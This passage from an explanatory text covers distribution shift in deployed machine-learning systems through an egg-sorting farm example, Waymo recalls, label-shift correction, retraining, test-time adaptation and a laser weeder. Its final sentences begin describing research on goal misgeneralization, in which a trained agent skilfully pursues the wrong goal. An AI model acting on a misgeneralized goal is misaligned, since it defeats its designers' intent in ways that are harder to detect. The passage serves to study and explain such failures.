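| Rewritten grading rule | Recorded photographs, graded again | Some of the old labels are now wrong |
| New version of the software | Recorded photographs | It may fail on eggs that the old version got right |
| First heatwave, or first wet month outdoors | Small live share | More cracked, soft-shelled or dirty eggs |
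| Drift alarm that matches nothing in the records | Small live share | Nobody knows yet what has changed |

### Replaying a change on old data

After a change, correct labels for new inputs may be slow to arrive. Leest and colleagues reproduce the change on old data that is already labelled and measure how well the model does on the altered copy. They call this approach online model testing.

The running example is a music service with a model that predicts which subscribers will cancel. The company can only check these predictions weeks later. One day the recorded listening activity drops. Two possible causes would look the same in the recorded numbers. Subscribers may really be listening less, in which case more of them will cancel. Or the step that matches subscribers to their listening records may have failed and filled in zeros, in which case the model is receiving wrong data about subscribers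 whose behaviour hasn't changed.

Earlier methods assume one explanation or the other. If the subscribers have changed, the right test gives more weight to the old records of people who listened little. If the recording has changed, the right test keeps the old answers and alters the activity figures. Leest and colleagues simulated both kinds of change and measured how far each estimate was from the model's true F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1:

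| What really changed | Estimate assumes no change | Estimate assumes subscribers changed | Estimate assumes recording changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the activity figures turn to zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

A wrong assumption was worse than assuming that nothing had changed. Their own method therefore reproduces both changes. It uses the system's logs to find which recording steps have failed and how often, and introduces the same failures into the old records. It then reweights those records to match today's mix of subscribers, using only information that the failures haven't affected.

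On twelve public datasets with simulated gaps, the resulting estimates of accuracy were off by 1.7 points on average, compared with 3.4 when assuming no change. On the subscriber data, the errors were 3.0 and 13.5 points. But assuming no change was slightly more accurate for estimating the F1 score of a model that predicts loan defaults, with the same kind of gaps in its data.

Rerunning the test with one fault removed can also show whether that fault is worth repairing. In a simulated twelve-week case with several faults at once, a failed match with the subscribers' profiles affected many records in week 6, but repairing it would have gained very little. A wrong list of payment types mattered much more. In week 12, repairing out-of-date activity figures would have lowered the F1 score.

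The farm could use the same idea if a warmer lamp and a paler flock arrived in the same week. The staff would photograph some eggs under both lamps, apply the difference in tint to the old graded photographs, and make photographs of the kind of egg the new hens lay count for more. They would choose those photographs by the eggs' weight, which would still be comparable, because the lamp has changed the colour readings. Testing with and without the tint would show whether it was worth putting the old lamp back.

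Leest and colleagues tested the method only on tables of data, not photographs. They created the faults themselves and mostly assumed that the engineers had identified them all. In week 8 of the simulated case, the method missed a sharp fall in performance when the real cancellation rate had nearly doubled. The old data must also contain examples of whatever has become more common. Reweighting data on brown eggs can't show how the system would handle duck eggs, so replaying old data can help decide whether to move on to a shadow run but can't replace the shadow run.

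### Waymo's preparations

Waymo, a driverless taxi company, has expanded in stages for years. It must report safety defects to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), so both its expansion plan and its defects are on record.

An automated vehicle's operating conditions are called its operational design domain. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes the domain of Waymo's ride service in San Francisco and Phoenix at the time, which excluded parking lots in densely populated areas and freeways, though Waymo might add freeways later. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company decides whether to operate in each new environment after a readiness review, then monitors whether the cars meet the measures it based the approval on.

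Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) announced driverless operation in Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, and described how the company approaches a new city. Waymo compares its driving there with a proven baseline, looks for local differences and adjusts the software where necessary. It wrote that these differences "are becoming fewer with every city".

*Waymo begins fully autonomous testing in Detroit, other northern cities* (2026) describes a launch in stages. In Detroit, Waymo first mapped the streets, then drove for months with a person at the wheel, and in the autumn of 2026 began sending out cars with nobody at the wheel. Its employees will be the first passengers, and the public will follow at a date Waymo hasn't set.

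*Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes Waymo's separate preparation for winter in four steps. The company collected tens of thousands of miles of driving in snow, in places such as Michigan's Upper Peninsula. It built software that distinguishes snow, slush and ice from bare road and slows the car when the tyres lose grip. It tested the cars on real roads, on closed courses and in simulation, including a simulated New Orleans in a once-in-a-century snowfall. Finally, it planned to expand with "clear guidelines about when our vehicles will operate based on local conditions". A farm would be doing something similar if it photographed eggs in August before relying on its sorter that month.

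In September 2026, Waymo began offering public rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, gradually admitting people from a list of tens of thousands, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. It was still testing its cars in snow in late November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Waymo can learn little from September rides in Denver about driving there in January, so the main test of its snow preparations with paying passengers is still to come.

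### The faults that appeared

The first large fault came from a software update, with no change of city or weather. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces it to a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo put the release on most of its cars in mid-September, and its monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. It released a corrected version in stages between 5 and 17 November. There were no collisions, but Waymo knew of 12 police citations, and the recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

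Running the release on a small share of the cars first might not have caught the fault. If only 5% of those cars had run it over the same seven weeks, they would have collected 0.6 citations on average, with a 55% chance of none at all. Citations cover only some of the cases, though, so a trial in which people reviewed every stop for a school bus would have had a much better chance of catching the fault. The farm has the same reason to check extra flagged eggs instead of waiting for customers to complain.

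Rain caused the next problem when an empty Waymo car had to be pulled from high water in San Antonio on 4 April 2026, according to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026). On 20 April, another empty car there detected water across a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down but kept going, and was swept away by a flooded creek. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo narrowed the "approved scope of operation" that same day, using weather rules and map changes to keep cars off faster roads that were likely to flood. It then worked on a permanent remedy.

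Narrowing the operating conditions was quick, but it depended on predicting where the water would be. After a software update in May, a car drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, as Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) notes. Waymo paused service in five southern cities that month. San Antonio's service resumed in September and opened to all riders in October, according to KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026). When heavy rain reached San Francisco on 18 November, the cars failed differently, stopping in or near the water and blocking junctions. Waymo suspended service that day and again on 23 November, this time before the storm arrived.

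Freeways were an addition to the operating conditions, and the faults there kept returning in new forms. Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the following spring:

- In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures.
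- On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again.
- In June, it updated the software to recognise construction zones better and slow down in them, and freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

In November, three Waymo cars entered roadworks on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the company then stopped freeway trips everywhere. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, without collisions or injuries. Waymo recalled all 4,488 vehicles as a result, and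 the remedy for now is to keep them off freeways. It issued a second recall of the same vehicles because some did not stay stopped for police hand signals.

Ramp signs, cones and a line of police cars all mean that a lane is closed, but a fix for one evidently didn't cover the others. The June update was on the road for more than four months before the November incidents. That is a lot of driving, but none of these reports gives the number of closures of each kind that the cars met in that time.

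The overall record is much better than the list of faults suggests. Rivers cites the company's figure of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. In Denver, police had responded to four crashes involving Waymo cars, all minor and none Waymo's fault, according to Denver7's *State law leaves Denver with little control over driverless cars*. The same city briefing described a car that drove into a farmers' market because the software mistook a moved road-closure sign for the edge of the road, and others that drove onto wet asphalt. Driverless cars can have a low average crash rate and still have a serious weakness around roadworks, because roadworks make up a small part of all driving.

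Who can order a company to scale back a launch also differs from place to place. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the state's freeway ban will stay until Waymo proves to the state that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. In Colorado, Waymo ticked a box to certify that its technology was safe, and Denver has no power to demand data or withdraw the permit.

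## Responding to a shift: manual handling, recalibration and retraining

After the San Antonio flood, Waymo narrowed its operating conditions first and worked on a permanent remedy afterwards, and the same order suits the farm. If hand checks show that the sorter misgrades a fifth of the neighbour's blue eggs, people can take over grading them within minutes. Adjusting the sorter's outputs takes hours and retraining it takes days or weeks, so people need to grade the blue eggs in the meantime.

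### Taking the new eggs off the belt

The simplest first step is to grade the eggs from the neighbour's crates by hand and keep running brown eggs past the camera. This works because the staff know which crates came from the neighbour. If the blue eggs were already mixed in with the others, the farm would have to rely on its out-of-distribution detector, which misses some of them.

If a person can grade an egg every three seconds (an invented figure), one person can grade an hour's 300 blue eggs in 15 minutes. Grading the whole belt would take 12 or 13 people, so the farm can only go back to full manual sorting if it slows the belt or stores eggs. Larger plants have less room to do this. Patel and colleagues wrote in 1998 that lines commonly ran at over 85,000 eggs an hour, and that people working under this pressure threw out good eggs and let bad ones through.

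The farm can keep sorting partly automated by returning to the last stage of its launch that went well, such as sorting half the belt, or by limiting the sorter to eggs from the old flock.

Hand grading also helps with recalibration and retraining. If the graders save each label with a photograph, a ten-hour day at 300 eggs an hour gives 3,000 labelled pictures of the kind of egg missing from the training data.

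### Correcting the probabilities

Some shifts don't call for a new model. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that 3% to 5% of eggs have cracks before processing, and that the figure can reach 10% with an old flock or faulty collection equipment. If only the shares of the classes have changed, the farm can correct the sorter's outputs with arithmetic, as Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker explain in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*. It multiplies the probability of each class by that class's new share over its old share, then rescales the results to add up to one:

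corrected probability of class k = r(k) · p(k) ÷ (sum of r · p over all classes)

Here p(k) is the sorter's probability for class k, and r(k) is the new share of k divided by the old share. Suppose the cracked share was 4% in training, a little below the 5% in earlier examples, and rises to 10% as the flock ages. The sorter gives one egg with a faint line a 30% chance of being cracked:

| Class | Old share | New share | r | Sorter's probability | r × probability | Corrected probability |
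|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 93% | 87% | 0.94 | 68% | 0.64 | 45% |
| Cracked | 4% | 10% | 2.5 | 30% | 0.75 | 53% |
| Dirty | 3% | 3% | 1 | 2% | 0.02 | 1% |

The egg moves from the sound lane to the cracked lane. Its photograph is as typical of a cracked egg as before, but there are now two and a half times as many cracked eggs. In effect, the correction lowers the threshold for calling an egg cracked from about 50% to about 27%.

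The farm needs to know the new shares. If staff grade 600 random eggs and find 60 cracked, the cracked share is 10%, give or take 2.4 points. The farm can also estimate the share without new labels, using the sorter's known error pattern. Suppose the sorter catches 85% of cracked eggs and wrongly calls 0.5% of the others cracked (invented figures). If it now labels 8.95% of the belt cracked, the true share c must satisfy

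0.85c + 0.005(1 − c) = 0.0895

which gives c = 10%. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, proved that this approach works even with a biased or inaccurate classifier. It fails if the classifier's outputs can't tell the classes apart, for example if the sorter called sound and cracked eggs "cracked" equally often.

Saerens and colleagues' own method starts from the old shares, corrects every egg's probabilities, averages them to get new shares, and repeats until the shares settle. They tested it on artificial data with two classes that were equally common in training. When one class fell to 10% of the test cases, the method estimated its share at 14.7%. Even with this rough estimate, the correction raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% reached with the true share. When the shares had not changed, the correction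 lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points.

This averaging method needs accurate probabilities, and neural networks are often overconfident. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) proposes a method that depends less on the exact probabilities. It first counts the predicted labels of the items the classifier is surest about. It then adds the remaining items from most to least certain, correcting each prediction using the label shares counted so far. It beat the averaging method on two standard image collections, but it still needs a fairly accurate classifier.

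All of these estimates go wrong if something other than the shares has changed. For example, a scratch on the lens might look like a crack in every photograph. The estimated share of cracked eggs would rise, and the correction would send even more sound eggs to the cracked lane. Ageing hens change the shares, but their shells also fade. Grading a few hundred eggs by hand before applying a correction would reveal most such mistakes.

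The correction can't handle a new class. No duck eggs appeared in training, so their old share is zero, and computing the ratio means dividing by zero. The sorter also gives no probability for ducks to multiply. Leaving ducks out of the formula doesn't help, because rescaling makes the probabilities of the three old classes add up to 100% again.

Garg and colleagues' PULSE method avoids this problem with a second classifier, which estimates the chance that an egg belongs to one of the known classes. If that chance is 30% for the egg in the table, its corrected probabilities shrink to 14% for sound, 16% for cracked and under 1% for dirty, and the remaining 70% goes to the new class. But the farm has to train the second classifier on photographs from the belt, so the correction is no longer quick to make.

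### Reusing the old photographs

To retrain the sorter, the farm needs labelled examples of the new eggs. A random sample of 1,000 blue eggs might contain only 50 cracked ones, so the staff may prefer to collect extra cracked eggs until half of the set is cracked. A network trained on that set would greatly overestimate how often eggs are cracked. The label-shift correction also fixes this. If 5% of the eggs on the belt are cracked, it lowers an estimated 80% chance of a crack to about 17%. Saerens and colleagues had this kind of situation in mind, such as a medical study that recruits as many patients as healthy people. The extra cracked eggs shouldn't all come from the sorter's cracked lane, because that lane lacks the cracked eggs that the sorter misses.

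Labelling takes time, so it is tempting to get more out of the old photographs. *Importance weighting* makes each one count in training according to how much more common its kind has become:

weight = Q(x, y) ÷ P(x, y)

Suppose pale shells appear in 5,000 of the 50,000 photographs from the training distribution P, but make up half of the eggs now on the belt, whose distribution is Q. Each pale photograph gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5, and each darker one gets 0.5 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.56. The weighted collection then has the same balance of pale and darker shells as the belt.

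Uneven weights reduce how much information the data provide. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 18,000, so the 50,000 photographs provide about as much information as 18,000 equally weighted ones. If only 50 of the old photographs showed pale shells, each would get a weight of 500, and the effective sample size would be about 200. In an experiment in *Mandoline* (2021), a handful of old examples that resemble the new data likewise receive very high weights.

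Weighting can't help if the old data contain no examples of the new kind. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, give the example of predicting heart failure from a dataset that includes only men, which no choice of weights can make representative of women.

Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, proved that the weighted error is always too low when the old data don't cover part of the new data, because it leaves that part out. Suppose white eggs are 20% of the eggs on the belt and absent from the old photographs, and the sorter misclassifies 2% of brown eggs and 30% of white eggs. The true error is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.6%, but the weighted error is only 1.6%. Training to reduce the weighted error therefore doesn't teach the sorter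 to classify white eggs.

One remedy starts with a small labelled sample of new data, which a program splits into examples that resemble the old data and examples that don't. The first group is used to set the weights for the old data, and the second is added directly to the training set. For the farm, this means photographing and labelling some white eggs.

Weighting also has less effect on neural networks than on simpler models. According to *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), importance weights affect the model early in training, but the effect fades as training continues. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated some of the experiments with broadly the same result. One likely reason is that once a network fits every training photograph, it has no mistakes left for the weights to emphasise.

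Dockès and colleagues found that weighting can do harm. They used a British health database to predict whether people smoked, training on one age group and testing on another. Weighting improved a simple linear model but worsened a more flexible one, which already handled both age groups, so the weights only added noise.

Adding new labelled photographs to the old ones is therefore usually the better choice. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) explain in the survey *Domain Generalization* that training on several domains helps a model find patterns that hold in all of them. The egg detectors described earlier also did better when trained on two sets of eggs instead of one.

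### Updating only some layers

A common shortcut is for the farm to retrain only the last layers of the network and leave the early ones unchanged, since those pick out general features such as edges and colours. Adjusting fewer numbers takes less computing and lowers the risk of fitting chance patterns in a small set of new photographs.

Chiatti, Bertoglio and colleagues (2023), in *Surgical fine-tuning for Grape Bunch Segmentation under Visual Domain Shifts*, tried this in vineyards. Their network outlines each bunch of grapes in a picture. They first trained it on pictures of five grape varieties in Brazil, then used pictures of Red Globe vines, taken by a robot in Piacenza, Italy, in 2021, to update either the whole network or one part at a time. The test pictures came from Piacenza a year later. The scores are average precision, where 1 is perfect:

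| What was new in the 2022 pictures | All layers updated | Last layers only | Best middle part |
|---|---|---|---|
| The year | 0.254 | 0.226 | 0.395 |
| The year and the camera angle | 0.387 | 0.409 | 0.463 |
| The year and leaves hiding the grapes | 0.342 | 0.290 | 0.469 |
| The year and the variety (Cabernet Sauvignon) | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.068 |
| The year and the variety (Ortrugo, a white grape) | 0.022 | 0.021 | 0.102 |

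The best result in the first row came from updating a single block of layers, about 1.2 million of the network's 45.3 million parameters. The advantage is probably smaller than it looks, because each test set contained only 100 to 138 bunches and the last column shows the best of many options, chosen using the test scores. The best part to update also varied between rows, so a farm would have to try several and compare them on separate eggs.

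No option worked on the new varieties. The pictures of those varieties were also darker and lower in resolution, with more bunches in each, so the variety may not be the only cause of the failure.

### Forgetting

If the farm retrains its sorter only on blue eggs, the sorter may get worse at brown ones. The network uses the same weights for both, and retraining adjusts them to reduce mistakes on blue eggs without measuring new mistakes on brown ones. Researchers call this decline *forgetting*.

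Suppose the retrained sorter gets 3% of blue eggs wrong, but its error rate on brown eggs has risen from 2% to 15% (invented figures). If the neighbour then stops sending eggs, the farm's new sorter will make more than seven times as many mistakes as the old one.

Heat, mud and young flocks come and go, so the farm should keep its old photographs and include them in each retraining, even when the eggs currently on the belt look different. If a new grading rule changes the labels of any of them, the farm must regrade those photographs.

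Other methods can also limit forgetting. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, write that the most successful approaches favour stability, and that many recent ones freeze most of the network and train only its last layer. Another approach also trains the new version to match the old version's outputs. The farm could instead keep separate sorters for brown and blue eggs and have staff choose one for each batch. This avoids forgetting, but staff must know which eggs are coming.

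### Models that adjust themselves

*Test-time adaptation* changes a model while it runs, using only the unlabelled inputs it receives. The mildest form updates the averages that many networks use to rescale their internal signals. If a warmer lamp shifts the colours of every photograph, new averages can cancel part of the shift.

A stronger form, called Tent, also adjusts some of the network's weights to make its answers more confident. It does this by reducing their entropy:

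entropy = −(sum of p · ln p over all classes)

Tent adjusts a model to lower the entropy of its predictions, which makes them more confident. Probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25% have an entropy of 1.08, while 94%, 4% and 2% have an entropy of 0.27. Lowering entropy can help when the top answer is usually right. But if the sorter gives a clean blue egg a 55% chance of being dirty, Tent makes "dirty" more likely for the next blue egg, and the error grows. A sorter that was certain every egg was sound would have zero entropy and would miss every cracked or dirty egg.

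Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, tested such methods on streams of 7.5 million photographs with artificial damage that gradually changed from one type to another. Of seven published methods that update a network's weights, six ended up less accurate than the original network on at least one of three difficulty levels. These are some of the average accuracies:

| Method | Easy stream | Medium stream |
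|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% |
| New averages only | 42.6% | 27.9% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| EATA, which skips uncertain or repetitive inputs and limits changes to the weights | 48.2% | 35.4% |
| RDumb, which resets to the original weights every 1,000 steps | 49.3% | 38.9% |

RDumb resets every 1,000 steps of 64 photographs each, so on the farm it would reset after 64,000 eggs, or a little over four hours. It matched or beat the more elaborate methods in most of the tests. Every published method except EATA did worse than no adaptation, and with another type of network EATA did too.

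Many later methods run two copies of the network, a teacher that supplies the labels and a student that learns from them. At each step, the teacher typically keeps 99.9% of its own weights and takes 0.1% from the student. Sójka and colleagues show that this slow updating only delays the problem. The original network contributes 37% of the teacher's weights after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000, by which point the student's mistakes have become part of the teacher.

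With one such method, accuracy on a standard sequence of damaged photographs was 27.3%, compared with 18.0% for the original network. Over 20 repeats of the sequence, average accuracy fell to 7.9%. Freezing the teacher network at its original weights gave 28.8% on the single sequence and 31.3% over the 20 repeats. A teacher that changed very slowly beat the frozen one over 20 repeats but did much worse over 100, so a short trial can make the wrong setting look better.

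Adaptation doesn't always end in collapse. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) reports none over 256 batches of photographs that cycled through six kinds of damage. Tent's accuracy on one kind rose from 74.4% to 76.4% when that kind came up again. But that is a short run compared with Press and colleagues' streams, which each lasted about 117,000 batches.

The farm's sorter may be especially vulnerable because it has only three classes and most eggs are sound. On text tasks, *CTTA-T* (2025) describes Tent as the first method to fail, with its answers skewing towards particular classes. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) suggests that having fewer classes may lead to early collapse, though its test still had 109 classes. A farm trying adaptation could run it in shadow mode first, reset it every few hours and keep grading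 random samples.

### Testing the updated sorter

An update can repair one group of eggs and damage another, so the farm has to test it on the old kinds of eggs as well as the new one. These invented results show why:

| Eggs | Error before the update | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| Brown, young hens | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| Brown, old hens | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Brown, muddy from October | 3.4% | 5.8% |
| Blue | 20.0% | 4.0% |
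| Average of the four groups | 7.0% | 3.6% |

The average error has almost halved, but errors on muddy eggs have risen by more than two-thirds. The farm could use the new version until the rains start and collect more muddy eggs in the meantime. Zhou and colleagues describe a further test, which leaves out one domain at a time. The farm would train without one flock's photographs, test on that flock, and repeat for every flock. The results would give a rough idea of the error on the next unfamiliar flock.

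The test eggs should come from different crates and days than the retraining eggs. Staff who try several versions of the model should use one set of eggs to choose between them and another set to measure the chosen version's error.

Retraining also invalidates some settings from the old version. It changes the network's internal features, so the out-of-distribution detector needs a new threshold, and any drift alarm that uses those features needs a new reference sample. The label-shift correction needs the class shares from the new training set. After these updates, the sorter can return to service in stages, as at launch.

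### Agreeing on updates in advance

In regulated fields, an update may also need official approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices agree on some updates with it beforehand through a *predetermined change control plan*, as described in its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Once the FDA has authorised a device with such a plan, the maker can make the changes it covers without a new marketing application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Some changes still require a new application.

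According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should contain the planned changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. For example, the maker of a breast-screening program might plan to set new thresholds whenever a hospital upgrades its X-ray software, as the Scottish service had to do. The plan could state how many local X-rays the maker would use and what share of cancers the program must still catch.

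The farm could make a similar agreement with its main buyer:

| Part of the plan | What the farm and the buyer might agree |
|---|---|
| Changes allowed | New class shares each month, and retraining for a new flock of hens under the same camera |
| Method | At least 3,000 labelled eggs from the new flock, old photographs kept in training, separate test eggs |
| Limits | At most 2.5% error on the new flock, and no old group worse by more than half a point |
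| Impact and fallback | Possible forgetting of muddy or old-flock eggs, with a return to the previous version or hand sorting |
| Not covered | A class for duck eggs, a new camera or a new grading rule |

A sorter that adapts continuously would be harder to fit into such a plan, because its model weights would change every few seconds and nobody could test each version before it ran. Generative AI, which produces text or images instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes, raises further questions, and in August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to evaluate medical devices that use it before sale and monitor them afterwards.

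## Whether broader training removes the problem

Hand sorting, recalibration and retraining all start after the eggs have changed. A farm could instead buy a sorter trained on far more variety, so that fewer changes would fall outside its training data. If the training photographs had shown blue, white and speckled eggs from a hundred farms, they would have included eggs like those in the neighbour's crates.

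### How many kinds are left to meet

If a kind of egg makes up a share p of all eggs, the chance that n randomly chosen photographs include none of that kind is (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Training photographs | Kind that is 1 egg in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.7% | 61% | 95% |
| 1 million | practically 0 | 0.005% | 37% |
| 150 million | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

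The largest collection would hold about 150 examples of even the rarest kind, which may be enough to learn from. A maker can also estimate how often kinds missing from a collection will appear, using the Good-Turing estimate, a standard statistical rule that divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of examples. If 25 oddities each appeared once in 50,000 photographs, about 0.05% of future eggs, or seven or eight an hour, would be of a kind missing from the collection.

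Both sums are valid only if the photographs are a random sample of the eggs the sorter will handle. A flock of brown hens lays no blue eggs, so 150 million photographs of its eggs would contain none. The photographs have to vary in the features that will later change. The cowpea detectors, for instance, worked well on new plant varieties but much worse in a new year or at a new site.

### A weeding machine trained on 150 million plants

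Carbon Robotics, a Seattle company, sells the LaserWeeder, a machine that faces much the same problem as the egg sorter. A tractor pulls it along the crop rows, cameras photograph the ground, a neural network distinguishes crops from weeds, and lasers burn the weeds.

Carbon Robotics used to have to label new pictures and retrain its model whenever a new weed appeared or a familiar one looked different because of the soil or the weather, according to SlashGear's *New AI Model Lets Farm Robots Identify Weeds*. Chief executive Paul Mikesell said this took around 24 hours each time. In the usual process, he told Precision Farming Dealer, the software flags a plant when its confidence falls below 80 to 90%, people identify the plant, and the labelled image goes into later training. This process misses any plant the software confidently mislabels.

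In February 2026 the company launched its Large Plant Model. It says it trained the model on 150 million labelled plants, and that a farmer can now adapt the machine within minutes by picking two or three photographs on a tablet. Mikesell told Precision Farming Dealer that a single photograph of a new plant is enough. Loria (2026) reports in *AI-powered LaserWeeder scans 150 million images to identify weeds* that the pictures came from more than 175 machines working in over 100 crops and 15 countries. All of these claims come from the company itself.

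Alex Sergeev, the company's chief technology officer, explained the change of method to Oitzman (2026) in *Carbon Robotics partners with iMerit to power instant in-field AI customization*. The old model outputs a confidence that a plant is a weed or a crop. The new one compares the plant with examples the farmer has labelled "crop" or "weed". Sergeev did not describe the calculation, but a simple version would store the features of each example, score each new plant's similarity to them from 0 to 1, and use the label of the closest match. Suppose an unfamiliar seedling in an onion field scores 0.62 against the nearest onion and 0.58 against the nearest weed (invented figures), so the machine spares it. The farmer then labels one photograph of it "weed", and the next such seedling scores 0.93 against that photograph, so the laser fires.

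This version doesn't change the network's weights, so the network can't forget the old plants. It also handles one kind of concept drift, where a plant that is a crop on one farm may be a weed on the next, because the farmer's examples show which it is. An egg sorter built this way might handle a new rule on hairline cracks after staff relabelled a few examples.

The comparison fails if the network gives two different plants nearly the same features, as Li and colleagues' network did with cats and dogs. If onion seedlings had a similarity score of 0.88 with the stored onions but 0.90 with the new weed photograph, adding that one photograph would make the lasers fire at the crop. Training on 150 million plants should make this confusion rarer, because the network has to tell more pairs of plants apart.

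Carbon Robotics combines broad training with controlled lighting. Wessling (2025), in *How Carbon Robotics built the large plant model for its laser weeding robot*, reports that the machine's lamps flash five times as bright as the sun, which removes shadows from the pictures. Daylight therefore changes the photographs much less, so the network's input varies less. A hood and a fixed lamp would do the same for a camera above an egg belt.

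### What the field trials tested

Thierry Besancon of Rutgers University and Lynn Sosnoskie of Cornell University tested the machine in three trials on spinach, peas and beet in New Jersey and New York in 2024. They used a demonstration unit from the company (Rutgers, 2025). According to the summary of their published results reproduced in *Lasers match common herbicides at zapping weeds* (2025), the lasered plots had at least 97% less weed biomass than untreated plots by the end of the season. The number of weeds fell by at least 66%, and the survivors were mostly small.

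Crop injury was about 1% in peas and 2 to 3% in spinach and beet, according to a summary of the trials from Rutgers (2026). That is good evidence that the machine seldom mistook a crop for a weed. It did worse on purslane and annual grasses, but a better network wouldn't help much with either, because purslane kept emerging in waves and the grasses' growing points are protected from the laser.

These trials tested the earlier system, as did a 2023 trial on Californian spinach. Growing Produce's *Auto Weeders Becoming Potent New Tools in Vegetable Fields* reports that the laser reduced both weeds and hand-weeding time in the spinach trial. *From Conventional to Connected* (Besancon and Sosnoskie, 2025) reports that a later onion trial used the company's first-generation machine. The university results support laser weeding, but they don't show whether two or three photographs can replace a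 day of retraining. The best evidence that they can is a farm manager's praise for the feature in the company's press release.

The company could test this fairly easily by leaving one crop out of training and taking the machine to a field of it. People would label every plant in some of the rows, then count the crop seedlings hit and the weeds missed before the machine received any photographs, after one photograph and after three. If the machine hit none of 3,000 crop seedlings, the true rate of such hits would almost certainly be below 0.1%.

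### The unusual cases that remain

A broader model still meets inputs unlike its training data, and its low average error rate can make the remaining failures harder to find. Suppose a broadly trained egg sorter misgrades only 0.5% of ordinary eggs but half of a rare kind that makes up 0.1% of the belt (all figures invented). It makes about 82 mistakes an hour, down from 300 with the original sorter, and seven or eight of the 82 are on the rare kind. Staff who check 600 eggs a day would find about three mistakes a day instead of 12, and one on the rare kind only about every three days, so they might reasonably conclude that the checks were a waste of time.

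The tests on aircraft and on the industrial sorting machine showed that a stronger network isn't necessarily better at spotting unfamiliar items. A network trained on a large part of the internet has an advantage over one trained only on photographs from one flock, because its training data presumably includes duck eggs. But Li and colleagues found that even such a network confused some new images with familiar ones.

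Carbon Robotics itself keeps people available for unusual cases on another product, a kit that drives tractors. Mikesell told Precision Farming Dealer that the kit's catalogue of field obstacles is less complete than the catalogue of plants. Loria reports that when the tractor meets an obstacle it can't classify, it connects to the company's operations centre, where staff can step in.

Weeding by machine can also change which weeds grow in a field. Besancon and Sosnoskie warn that weeding by camera can favour weeds that look like the crop, because those survive to set seed. Suppose one weed in 10,000 is a lookalike, and the machine kills 99% of ordinary weeds but only half of the lookalikes (all figures invented). The ratio of lookalikes to ordinary weeds grows 50-fold each season, so lookalikes would be a fifth of the weeds after two seasons and more than 90% after three. Seeds left in the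 soil from earlier years would slow this down. New pictures from the machines wouldn't necessarily correct the problem, since the network would label many of the lookalikes "crop" with high confidence. A farmer who noticed the lookalikes could label a few photographs to correct the network, if the features of the two plants differed enough.

### When a system acts on the wrong goal

A machine that chooses a series of actions can skilfully do the wrong thing, which can be harder to recognise than a sorter putting an egg in the wrong lane.

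Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), using a simple video game called CoinRun. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for good results, and adjusts itself to collect more. The CoinRun agent starts at the left of a level, must get past obstacles and enemies, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

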